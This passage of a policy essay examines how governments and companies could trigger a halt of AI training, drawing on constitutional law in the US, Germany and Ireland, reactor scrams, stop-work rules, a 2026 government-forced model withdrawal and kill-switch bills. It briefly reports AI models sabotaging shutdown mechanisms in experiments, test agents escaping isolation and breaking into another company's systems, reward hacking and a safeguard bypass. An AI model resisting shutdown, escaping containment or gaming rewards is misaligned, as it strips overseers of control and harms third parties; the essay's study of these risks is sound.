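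The President's task was less mechanical than this description suggests, because he had to judge whether a foreign tariff was unreasonable. Two justices thought the provision did hand over lawmaking power. The majority answered with a long list of precedents. One was a 1794 law that authorized the President in advance, with hardly any condition, to close American ports to outgoing ships whenever he thought public safety required it.

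By the 1920s Congress was also leaving the size of the consequence open. The tariff law of 1922 directed the President to adjust duties until they equalized the costs of producing goods at home and abroad, but capped any change at half the original rate. He raised the duty on barium dioxide by the full half, from four cents a pound to six. An importer sued and lost in the Supreme Court. In *J. W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), Chief Justice Taft wrote that Congress may delegate such decisions if it lays down an "intelligible principle" for the official to follow.

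That is still the test, and it is easy to pass. The Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes for delegating too much, both in 1935, according to a comment in the Harvard Law Review, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). In June 2025, in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*, the Court declined by six votes to three to make the test stricter for laws that raise money. The case concerned a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Every quarter the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the share of revenue that phone companies must pay into the fund, which was 25.2 percent in early 2022.

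The challengers wanted Congress to set a numerical limit. The majority thought it enough that the law calls for "sufficient" contributions and describes which services and customers to support. They added that under a numerical rule, a law with an absurdly high cap would be valid but one with tight verbal standards would not. Justice Gorsuch noted in dissent that the contribution rate had risen from under 4 percent in 1998 to nearly 37 percent.

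Both sides agreed that Congress must give more guidance when more is at stake. A law that stops training at one government-owned laboratory would therefore probably need less detail than a law that could stop the whole AI industry.

### Who may make the finding

American courts are stricter about who activates the trigger. The 1985 deficit law set a maximum deficit for each year, falling to zero in 1991. If the deficit was going to be too large, the Comptroller General worked out across-the-board cuts, and the President had to order them. The Comptroller General heads GAO, the audit agency that works for Congress. GAO described its new role as holding the "trigger mechanism" for the cuts.

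In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ended that arrangement because Congress could remove the Comptroller General by joint resolution. The Court held that Congress may not keep the power to remove an officer who carries out the law. It did not object to the cuts being automatic. An auditor with no stake in the President's budget might well have been the more trustworthy judge, but under the ruling that could not justify the arrangement.

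The same act included a fallback clause: if the courts rejected the Comptroller General's role, the cuts would take effect only if Congress voted for them. In 1987 Congress gave the job of making the finding to the President's budget office, and the automatic cuts enacted in 2011 work the same way. Drafters of an AI trigger could include a similar clause naming a second person to make the finding if a court disqualifies the first.

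Private bodies may help the government make a finding, but they may not decide it. A private company prepares the forecasts behind the FCC's quarterly rate, which counts as approved if the agency makes no changes within 14 days of publishing it. Challengers complained that the agency merely rubber-stamped the company's figures, but the Supreme Court replied that an agency may agree with its advisers however often it likes, as long as their advice has no effect without its approval. By contrast, in 1936 the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. By analogy, a private testing company could measure an AI model's abilities for the American government, but an official would have to adopt the result.

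### Why Congress cannot keep a cheap veto

Congress used to delegate power to agencies on the condition that an agency's decision stood unless one or both chambers voted it down. The Supreme Court ruled this arrangement unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha, a student born in Kenya, had overstayed his visa, and an immigration judge had suspended his deportation. The House of Representatives voted to cancel the suspension, as the immigration law allowed. By seven votes to two, the justices held that such a cancellation is an act of legislation, so it must pass both chambers and go to the President for signature or veto. Justice White, who dissented, counted nearly 200 laws with similar provisions.

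The ruling made emergency powers much harder to end. Under a 1976 law, the two chambers could terminate a national emergency without the President's agreement. Congress amended the law in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the President can veto, so an emergency now continues unless the President agrees to end it or two-thirds of each chamber votes to override the veto. A legislature that wants to keep control of an advance authorization would do better to give it an expiry date, because the President then needs the legislature's vote to extend it.

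The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President "regulate" imports after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. In 2025 President Trump used it to impose tariffs on nearly every country, and within about a week he had raised one of the duties on Chinese goods from 34 percent to 84 and then to 125. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the act does not authorize tariffs.

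The six justices in the majority agreed on what the act's wording meant but not on the wider principle. Chief Justice Roberts and two others wrote that Congress must be explicit when it delegates a power this important, even in an emergency law. They contrasted the act with other tariff laws, one of which allows a surcharge of up to 15 percent for no more than 150 days. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough to decide the case. On either view, Congress could still expressly authorize emergency tariffs. A statute that creates an AI trigger should therefore state the consequence, because a court may refuse to read general words about emergencies as a power to shut down a laboratory.

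### Findings by international bodies

Congress once tried to authorize in advance the use of military force that an international body might request. The founders of the UN expected members to sign agreements placing specified forces at the Security Council's disposal. Section 6 of the UN Participation Act of 1945 allows the President to negotiate such an agreement and requires Congress to approve it. Once Congress has approved it, the President needs no further permission to send those forces when the Security Council calls for them, but he may not rely on this authorization to send more than the agreed number.

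No government has signed such an agreement, so section 6 has never operated. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, President Truman sent troops without asking Congress, in support of Security Council resolutions.

Under section 8 of the War Powers Resolution of 1973, no treaty, past or future, can be read as authorizing the use of American forces in hostilities unless Congress has also passed a law that specifically authorizes it. NATO's Article 5 therefore gives the President no statutory permission to fight. Presidents have claimed some power to use force under the Constitution, and the resolution does not settle how far that power goes.

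The resolution also contains a trigger. The President must withdraw forces after 60 days, or 90 if they need the time to leave safely, unless Congress has authorized them to stay. But the deadline depends on whether there are "hostilities", and in practice the President decides that. In 2011 the Obama administration continued its air operations in Libya past the deadline, arguing that they did not count as hostilities. A court might have resolved the question, but American judges usually avoid disputes of this kind.

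Trade and environmental treaties raise the same problem in a less dramatic form. The Montreal Protocol banned most uses of methyl bromide, a pesticide, in developed countries from 2005, but let the parties agree on exemptions for critical uses. In 2004 they approved 8,942 metric tons for the United States, of which 7,659 could come from new production. They also agreed that countries should draw on existing stocks and keep exempted use to the feasible minimum. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed the full 7,659 tons of new production. An environmental group sued, arguing that the agency had ignored those conditions.

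The group lost in the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The judges held that the parties' later decisions were political commitments, which other governments could enforce by negotiation but American courts could not enforce. If the decisions were law, Congress would have either delegated lawmaking to an international body or let it amend a treaty without the Senate. The judges thought either would raise serious constitutional questions, so they read the statute to avoid them. They gave the example of a fuel-saving treaty with France and Germany whose members later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, and wrote that nobody would think the agreement had changed American law.

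Judge Edwards agreed with the result but stressed that the decision was narrow and left open whether American courts must follow an international tribunal whose rulings the United States has promised to accept. The Supreme Court answered most of that question in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). It held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice did not bind Texas courts, even though the United States had an international duty to comply, because neither the treaties nor an act of Congress had made such judgments domestic law.

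Congress can write later international decisions into its own law. The Clean Air Act defines the Montreal Protocol to include adjustments that its parties adopt without ratification. The D.C. Circuit mentioned this definition but did not rule on whether Congress may adopt rules that have not yet been written. Congress was more cautious about methyl bromide, telling the EPA to follow the phaseout schedule as it stood on October 21, 1998, and to be no stricter. If the parties had later set an earlier deadline, American producers would apparently have kept the old one.

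### Germany's parliamentary army

The German constitution, the Basic Law, allows the country to join systems of collective security but has no general article on who decides to send troops abroad. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the question in July 1994, in cases about German crews on NATO planes over Bosnia, ships in the Adriatic and soldiers in Somalia. It held that Germany could take part in such missions, but that any armed deployment needed the approval of the Bundestag, the elected chamber of parliament, normally in advance. The court derived the approval requirement from the constitution's defence articles and from German practice since 1918.

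A law of 2005 turned the ruling into a procedure. The government's request must state the mission, the area, the maximum number of troops, the expected duration and the cost. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but not amend it, and it can recall the troops later. Three provisions save time:

- For minor deployments and for extensions of existing ones, the request counts as approved unless a parliamentary group or 5 percent of members demand a debate within seven days.
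- When danger is imminent, the government may act first but must seek approval without delay, and it must end the deployment if the Bundestag refuses.
- The same exception covers rescues that a public debate would endanger.

The first of these is a reversed default, and it is much easier to stop than the EU's deficit fines because a single parliamentary group can force a debate. It saves parliamentary time on uncontested matters without changing how contested ones are handled.

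The court has read the exceptions narrowly. In early 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, NATO surveillance planes with German crew members began patrolling Turkish airspace. The German government called the flights routine and did not ask the Bundestag to approve them. In May 2008 the court ruled that it should have, because there were concrete reasons to expect that the crews would be drawn into armed conflict. The judges said that doubtful cases should be decided in parliament's favor and that they would fully review the government's assessment. Even if a government had promised NATO its crews in advance, it could still need a Bundestag vote before they flew.

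The exception for imminent danger lets the government act before the Bundestag can vote, as it did in February 2011 when German military planes evacuated 132 people from Nafurah in Libya. The court held in 2015 that the government did not need approval afterwards, because the operation was already over and parliament could no longer influence it. The government still had to report on what it had done.

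The Basic Law does contain one true trigger, in Article 115a. A finding that Germany is under attack changes who commands the armed forces and how parliament works. It normally needs a two-thirds vote in the Bundestag and the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the states. But if an armed attack has begun and those bodies cannot act at once, the finding counts as made from the moment the attack started, even if nobody is alive or reachable to declare it. Eisenhower tried to solve the same problem by giving his commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons.

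### How much a parliament may promise to pay

In September 2011, during the euro crisis, Germany's Constitutional Court allowed guarantees for Greece and for a temporary rescue fund, but ruled that the Bundestag may not give up control of the budget through open-ended authorizations. The Bundestag also may not accept a permanent mechanism that makes Germany liable for other states' decisions if the consequences are impossible to calculate, and it must approve each large rescue individually.

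Lawmakers then tried to speed up decisions about the fund by delegating urgent or confidential ones to nine members of the budget committee. Two excluded members sued. In February 2012 the court struck down most of this arrangement because it shut nearly all elected members out of major budget decisions. The court did not accept urgency as a reason for using so small a body. It accepted confidentiality as a reason only for purchases of government bonds from investors, where advance publicity could defeat the purpose, and let the nine decide on those.

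The court was more permissive about a commitment with a fixed maximum. The European Stability Mechanism, the euro countries' permanent rescue fund, has a capital-call trigger. If the fund would otherwise miss a payment to its creditors, its managing director must call in capital that members have promised, and they have seven days to pay. In September 2012 the court let Germany join on two main conditions. Germany's total liability could not exceed €190 billion without the agreement of its own representative, and the fund's secrecy rules could not keep information from the Bundestag.

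A member that fails to pay loses its votes in the fund, much like a debtor under Article 19 of the UN Charter. The court therefore also wanted the Bundestag to keep enough money available, so that Germany would keep its say in how the fund used the rest. The cap made the trigger acceptable because the Bundestag knew the worst case when it voted.

### Ireland's triple lock

Ireland, which is militarily neutral, decides on larger troop deployments case by case rather than authorizing them in advance. To send more than 12 armed soldiers to an international peace operation, it needs a UN mandate, a government decision and a vote of the Dáil, the lower house of parliament. The Irish call this the triple lock. The mandate depends on foreign governments, since a veto in the Security Council can prevent it. (The General Assembly can also provide one, but rarely does.) In 2003 Ireland stayed out of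 an EU peacekeeping mission in Macedonia because the UN had not authorized it.

In March 2025 the government approved the outline of a reform that would drop the requirement for a UN mandate, require only that missions respect the UN Charter and international law, and raise the limit from 12 soldiers to 50. Ministers argue that Russia and the other permanent members of the Security Council should not be able to veto Irish deployments. Opponents see the UN mandate as a safeguard of neutrality and fear that without it a government with a Dáil majority could send troops wherever its partners wanted. Parliament can make the change by ordinary legislation because the triple lock is not in the constitution.

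Irish judges have been wary of other advance commitments in foreign policy. In *Crotty v. An Taoiseach* (1987), the Supreme Court stopped the government from ratifying a European treaty that obliged members to consult one another and to try to form a common foreign policy. That obligation was far looser than a trigger would be. The court held, by three votes to two, that the government could not limit its own freedom to decide foreign policy. Ireland had to amend its constitution by referendum before it could ratify the treaty.

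### Three decisions compared

Suppose a joint AI project asked each country for three promises: to shut down a data centre when a model crosses a threshold, to pay a fixed sum when an event occurs, and to use force against someone who breaks the rules. No court has ruled on an AI trigger, so the first row is entirely inference. The other rows apply existing rules to a new case.

| Promise | United States | Germany | Ireland |
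|---|---|---|---|
| Short shutdown of a data centre | Probably, if a statute sets the terms and an American official declares the finding | Probably, perhaps even on an international body's order | Probably, if a statute sets the terms |
| Payment of a fixed sum | Yes, if Congress has appropriated it | Yes, up to a maximum the Bundestag has approved | Yes, if the Dáil has approved the terms |
| Use of force abroad | Yes, by statute, but not by treaty alone | Generally not without a vote on the particular deployment, except in imminent danger | Not for a larger armed contingent, which needs all three consents |

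The shutdown is the easiest promise to keep in all three countries, because it resembles ordinary regulation. In the United States, *Field* would support a law requiring a named official to order a hold after finding that a model has crossed a stated threshold. The model's owner would probably not be entitled to a hearing first. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld immediate orders to stop dangerous mining, given that the mine's owner could get a prompt review afterwards.

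It is less certain that the project's own testers could make the finding for American purposes. The *Aurora* case supports allowing it, because Congress had made a law depend on what foreign governments did, and a test report is also an event abroad. The methyl bromide case counts against allowing it if the testers can change the threshold as well as apply it. Congress could reduce the risk by writing the threshold into the statute and letting the testers report only a score, but it would then have to pass a new law each time to revise the threshold.

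Germany has an easier route because Article 24 of the Basic Law lets parliament transfer sovereign powers to international institutions by statute. Eurocontrol, a European air traffic agency, directs aircraft over part of the country on that basis. Parliament could perhaps give a joint project a similar power to order a shutdown on German soil. In Ireland, an international agreement becomes domestic law only as far as parliament decides. *Crotty* might be an obstacle if the project could also make foreign policy choices for the state, but a short technical hold seems unlikely to count as such a choice.

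Whether a constitution lets a government commit to payments in advance depends mostly on whether the amount is capped. In 2012, Ireland's Supreme Court accepted the country's share of the European rescue fund, capped at about €11 billion, without requiring a referendum. The US Congress can appropriate money long before anyone needs it, as it does for unemployment benefits, but it can't stop a later Congress from repealing the appropriation before the money is paid out. A partner that wanted certainty would have to ask for the money at the start, perhaps in a separate account.

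The three countries differ most on the use of force. In 1955 the US Congress gave President Eisenhower standing permission to defend Taiwan if he judged it necessary. Germany requires a vote on its own deployments but has given allies more freedom to act from its territory. In 1984 its Constitutional Court let it host American nuclear missiles that only the US president could release, because the laws approving NATO membership already covered the arrangement. Ireland's constitution lets the government take whatever steps it considers necessary if the country is invaded, but a foreign data centre's breach of a hold would not be an invasion. If the project's members wanted to stop such a data centre by force, an American president would probably have decided whether to act while the German and Irish contingents were still waiting for votes.

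## What do reactor shutdowns and stop-work rules teach about halting an AI training run?

A constitution may let governments stop a training run without a council vote, but someone still has to build the shutdown mechanism and decide who may use it. Nuclear plants have had automatic shutdowns for decades, and in some other dangerous industries any worker may halt a job. A training run is in most respects easier to stop than a reactor, but it is much harder to know when to stop one.

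### How a reactor shuts down

Engineers call the rapid shutdown of a nuclear reactor a scram, or a trip. Instruments measure quantities such as the neutron level in the core, the pressure of the cooling water and the water level in the steam generators. Engineers work out safety limits for the plant, then choose set points short of those limits, at which the protection system must act. For one type of reactor, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives a pressure limit that protects the cooling system and two heat limits that protect the metal cladding around the fuel. In a typical Westinghouse reactor, the water runs at about 2,235 pounds per square inch, the high-pressure set point is about 2,385, and the safety limit is 2,735. The margin allows for instrument errors and the time it takes to stop the reaction.

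Four separate channels measure each quantity, and the reactor trips if any two of them reach the set point. Suppose each channel has a 1 percent chance of a false signal in some period and, when the danger is real, a 1 percent chance of staying silent. If the channels fail independently, the voting rule makes a large difference:

| Channels needed for a trip | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of a miss |
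|---|---|---|
| The only one installed | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Any one of four | 1 in 25 | 1 in 100 million |
| Any two of four | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 250,000 |
| All four | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 25 |

Under the two-of-four rule, a false alarm requires two channels to be wrong at once. If each channel has a 0.01 chance of either error, the six possible pairs give a false-alarm chance of about 6 × 0.01², or 0.0006. A miss requires three channels to fail to signal, which has a chance of about 4 × 0.01³, or 0.000004. Both errors are less likely than with a single channel, and a miss is about 150 times less likely than a false alarm. That suits a reactor, where a miss is far worse. Spare channels also let a plant test its protection system while the reactor is running, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*.

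The vote controls the power supply to the control rods, which absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. In a pressurized-water reactor, electric current holds the rods above the core. A trip signal opens circuit breakers that cut the current, and the rods fall into the core within seconds. A power failure has the same effect, so the reactor runs only while current holds the rods up. In a newer design that the NRC describes, the breakers are wired for a second two-of-four vote.

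A scram doesn't remove all the danger, because the fuel keeps producing heat. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but three of them melted down after the tsunami disabled their cooling.

### The breakers at Salem

At Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey, the current to the control rods ran through two breakers in series, so opening either one would shut down the reactor. On February 25, 1983, during a startup, the water in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system sent a valid shutdown signal, but neither breaker opened. According to *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01*, the operators shut down the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later.

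The breakers had also failed three days earlier. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*, operators had tripped the plant by hand that time too, and nobody realized that the automatic trip had failed, although the plant's computer had recorded it. The operators then restarted the reactor without fixing the fault. The NRC fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine up to then. The reactor was at low power both times and was not damaged, but *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem* calls this the first time a US commercial plant had failed to scram automatically on a valid signal.

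At Salem, both breakers stuck twice in a week because they had the same fault. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of sticking, both would stick together once in 10,000 attempts. The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to poor maintenance, which had worn out the part that opens each breaker when its voltage drops. The agency had warned plants about closely related problems in 1977, 1979 and 1981. Tripping the reactor by hand worked because it used a different mechanism in the same breakers. The NRC later required plants of this type to connect the automatic signal to that mechanism as well.

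The same caution applies to testing AI models. Four tests that miss the same problems may be little better than one, even if they look much better in the table.

After Salem, the NRC also changed the rules for restarting. It required Salem to complete a list of short-term repairs before restarting. It then required every plant to analyze each unscheduled shutdown, determine when it could restart safely, and keep the data needed for a diagnosis. A review of this kind on February 22 would probably have found the stuck breakers before they failed again.

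Plant operators have accepted many shutdowns in exchange for this protection. The NRC once estimated that anticipated transients, the ordinary disturbances that may require a scram, occurred about ten times a year, apparently at each reactor. US reactors now average less than one unplanned scram a year, and some of those are correct responses to real faults. At $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses roughly $1 million in sales for each day it is idle. Owners have therefore had good reason to reduce false alarms, and they have done so mostly by making plants more reliable while keeping the automatic trip.

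### When any worker may stop the job

Engineers can automate a shutdown only for dangers they have thought to measure. Stop-work authority lets any worker halt a task that looks dangerous, so it covers some of the dangers the engineers didn't think to measure.

On April 20, 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico got abnormal pressure readings while testing a well, accepted a mistaken explanation for them and carried on. The blowout that evening killed 11 people. The rig's owner already had a policy that let workers stop unsafe work.

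US offshore regulators made stop-work policies compulsory in 2013. Operators must authorize everyone on a facility to stop work, or refuse a task, when there is an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately, and the person in charge must ensure that the work stops in a safe and orderly way. Work resumes only when the person with ultimate authority on the facility decides that the danger is absent or over, and someone must record that decision in writing.

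The offshore rule requires that workers be able to stop work without fear of reprisal. American workers in general have a narrower right. As Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop*, the Supreme Court held in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980) that they may refuse work they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury. Whirlpool had reprimanded two men and sent them home without pay for the rest of their shift because they refused to step onto a wire screen after a colleague fell through it and died. The right protects a worker who steps away but does not let him stop anyone else. California goes a little further for oil refineries, where any employee may recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of the unit may order one.

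People often fail to use the authority they have. Pilots break off only about 3 percent of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to abandon such approaches, according to a Flight Safety Foundation report cited by Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. Pilots have rank, training and a clear instruction, so a lack of permission can't be the main reason. Anyone may press an escalator's stop button, but in February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than 20 minutes without pressing it, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

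This is only indirect evidence about drilling rigs. Nobody records the stops that offshore workers considered but didn't make, so it is hard to measure how much they underuse their authority. But an engineer in an AI laboratory would have similar reasons to hesitate. The warning might be ambiguous, the run might cost millions of dollars a day, and colleagues might be waiting for the result. California and Connecticut now forbid frontier developers to retaliate against safety employees who report certain serious dangers, but those laws don't give the employees the power to stop a run.

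### Stopping a training run

Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of a model and the state of its training. If they stop a run, they lose only the work since the last checkpoint and can resume from there or go back to an earlier one. According to Perez, the AI company Anthropic rolled back the training of a model called Mythos Preview in February 2026 after finding reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. In April it froze some of its training environments. It disclosed neither step until August, so until then outsiders could not judge what it did or learn from it.

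However, pausing a training run on 100,000 chips rented at $2 an hour each would cost a laboratory $4.8 million a day, minus whatever it earned by using the chips for something else. The lead a rival might gain is probably a bigger concern than the money, and a short pause limits both.

The condition is the hard part. Engineers know fairly well how pressure damages a pipe, so they can choose a set point and calculate the margin. Nobody has found an equivalent quantity for AI. Developers can measure computing power or test scores, but neither has a known relation to harm, and a model may perform differently when it recognizes a test. (Whether such tests could support a treaty trigger is a separate question.)

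Stopping becomes harder once a model is in use. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision:

- the model that generates its instructions
- its connections to tools and services
- the server that runs the agent's program
- the servers that run the model
- the chips
- the power supply

Different firms often control these, so stopping the agent at one may leave it active elsewhere. None of these stops can recall a message or reverse a payment. A training run, by contrast, usually has one operator who can stop all of it.

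A hold on training should also cover testing and internal use, which fall between training and release. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A hold on training alone would not have covered this test. OpenAI did restrict testing and internal use in August, when it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's highest danger level for hacking. It paused internal uses of Astra that lacked stronger security and moved the model to isolated test environments, but continued developing it.

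Unlike reactors, AI systems may resist being stopped. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task. In more realistic scenarios, models resisted in about 16 percent of cases. These experiments show that models can resist shutdown, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. Either way, controls outside the model's reach are safer, such as cutting off its access to the computers that run it. Some researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renews their authorization. A data center using these chips would shut down by default, as a reactor does with its control rods, but someone would still have to decide when to withhold renewal.

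Like spent reactor fuel, a model remains a hazard after its training is halted, though for a different reason. Anyone who steals its saved weights can run it elsewhere, so the laboratory has to keep guarding them while training is on hold.

### Perez's survey of stops

Perez distinguishes four kinds of interruption:

| Kind | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Escalator | Someone has to press the button |
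| Sequenced | Chemical plant | An abrupt stop can itself cause a release |
| Networked | Railway | Stopping one train affects those behind it |
| Distributed | AI agents | No one controls every part, and the system may resist |

On this scale, a scram is a sequenced stop, because operators have to keep cooling the fuel. Halting a training run at a single data center is closer to stopping the escalator. Once customers and other companies build agents with the model, stopping it becomes a distributed problem. This is a strong reason for a joint AI project to apply its trigger during training and testing, before release.

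To find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near misses. After setting aside cases in which AI was incidental, he had 1,213 incidents. In 972 of them, or 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 stops came from these sources:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
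| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic cutoff inside the system | 32 |

Perez found that in 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something needed for it was missing. In 506 of those, it was legal or institutional authority. But in the 35 cases where systems acted with little supervision, the missing element was usually technology (30 cases). Only six of those 30 involved software agents, and most of the rest involved vehicles and robots, so they provide little evidence about frontier models.

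We can't infer from the 80 percent figure how often an operator would stop a dangerous training run. The database collects things that went wrong, so a stop that prevented harm is less likely to be in it. Perez also does not count a withdrawal after the harm is complete. When a security robot ran into a child at a shopping mall in 2016, the mall took its robots out of service within days, but he recorded no stop.

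Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, first coded the incidents independently, and Perez settled disagreements by rules he had fixed beforehand. The models' answers on what had stopped the system matched in 80 percent of incidents, but more than 60 percent would have matched by chance because most incidents involved no stop. Their answers on whether a stop had been feasible matched in only 60 percent. Two models can also make the same mistake, just as both breakers failed at Salem. Perez checked 24 of the harder cases in which the models' answers matched, and changed five.

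The finding that stops were rare is more reliable than the explanation for it. Settling the disputed cases the other way would raise the share without a stop to about 86 percent. The explanation, that authority was usually missing, depends heavily on classifying deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, though Perez notes that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance.

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain binding requirements about stopping, but only three of these apply to systems in operation: the EU's AI Act, a Korean law on information technology and Vietnam's AI law. The EU act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar mechanism, but doesn't give any public authority the power to use it. None of the forty fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when the system may resume.

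### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the US government forced a stop without any procedure designed for it. Anthropic had just released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations for defensive cybersecurity work.

| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both versions |
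| June 11, evening | Amazon tells officials that it has found a way around Fable's safeguards |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both down, according to a source at the company |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a written directive |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable |
| June 26 | The government approves Mythos for some US organizations |
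| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable returns worldwide |

The directive was an "is-informed" letter notifying Anthropic that it needed an export license. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The letter barred access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both versions from everyone, including Americans.

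The government cited national security but gave no details in the letter. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would comply but objected that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process for doing so set out in statute and based on technical facts.

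Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), however, reports that officials had spent hours that Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously, and that fixing it or pausing access would have avoided the order. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, thought the government's response was far out of proportion.

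Anthropic later tested the technique on other models. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. This suggests a false alarm, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and the government has not published its evidence. Neither side could point to a standard, because nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a bypass must be to justify a withdrawal.

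Anthropic got Fable back online by training a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Government researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change. These steps resemble the review after a reactor scram, except that the two sides had to work out, while the model was offline, what would count as a sufficient repair.

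The episode is evidence against the argument that a government needs a pre-agreed trigger to act fast. A single government with no procedure stopped a model about a day after hearing of the problem, though a council of several governments might need a trigger. The lack of a procedure had a worse effect on how precisely the government targeted the stop and on the restart. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the government used a blunt tool because it had no standard way to assess such risks and no milder remedy. The models were offline for 18 days.

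Lawyers also disagree about whether the order was valid. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether giving someone access to a model counts as releasing the controlled technology. No AI-specific American law lets officials halt a running system, and an executive order signed the same month states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models.

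### Bills to create a stop power

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, developers of the most powerful AI systems would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use it.

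Under the bill described in TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the Secretary could act after a covered incident, such as a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Deaths and damage are easier to verify than a dangerous capability, but a trigger based on them leaves no safety margin, like a reactor shutdown that starts only after the fuel has melted. A loss of control might come before such harm, but officials would have to judge whether one had happened.

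The bill would let a company ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the Secretary would have five days to decide. The order would stay in force in the meantime. Perez points out that the bill sets no time limit on the order and no conditions for resuming.

Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the bill this year. By early October it had been referred to a House subcommittee but had not become law. California's PAUSE Act, a 2026 bill that also failed to become law, would have silenced a companion chatbot if a user showed credible signs of crisis twice within 72 hours. The chatbot could have resumed only after a human moderator reviewed the conversation, but the moderator would have worked for the company that ran the chatbot.

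## Can AI capability thresholds work as triggers?

AI companies have made if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated precaution if a model reaches a capability threshold, in an attempt to act before any harm occurs. Anthropic published the first set in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund). These promises have led companies to add safeguards and sometimes to pause part of the work on a model. No company is known to have halted a model's development altogether because the model crossed a threshold, and in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to do so.

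### From a threat to a response

OpenAI's rules on hacking are a good example of how a company gets from a threat to a response:

1. The threat is that a model, on its own or in the hands of an attacker, breaks into well-defended systems that people depend on.
2. The threshold puts that threat into words. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which places a model at the "Critical" level. The model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.
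3. The evaluation is a set of tasks that stand in for the threat, such as exploiting known flaws or breaking into a simulated company network.
4. The alert level is a score below the threshold at which the company must test more thoroughly or start preparing its response.
5. The finding is the company's decision, based on the scores and on expert opinion, that the model has crossed the threshold or might have.
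6. The response may be tighter security, restricted access or a halt.

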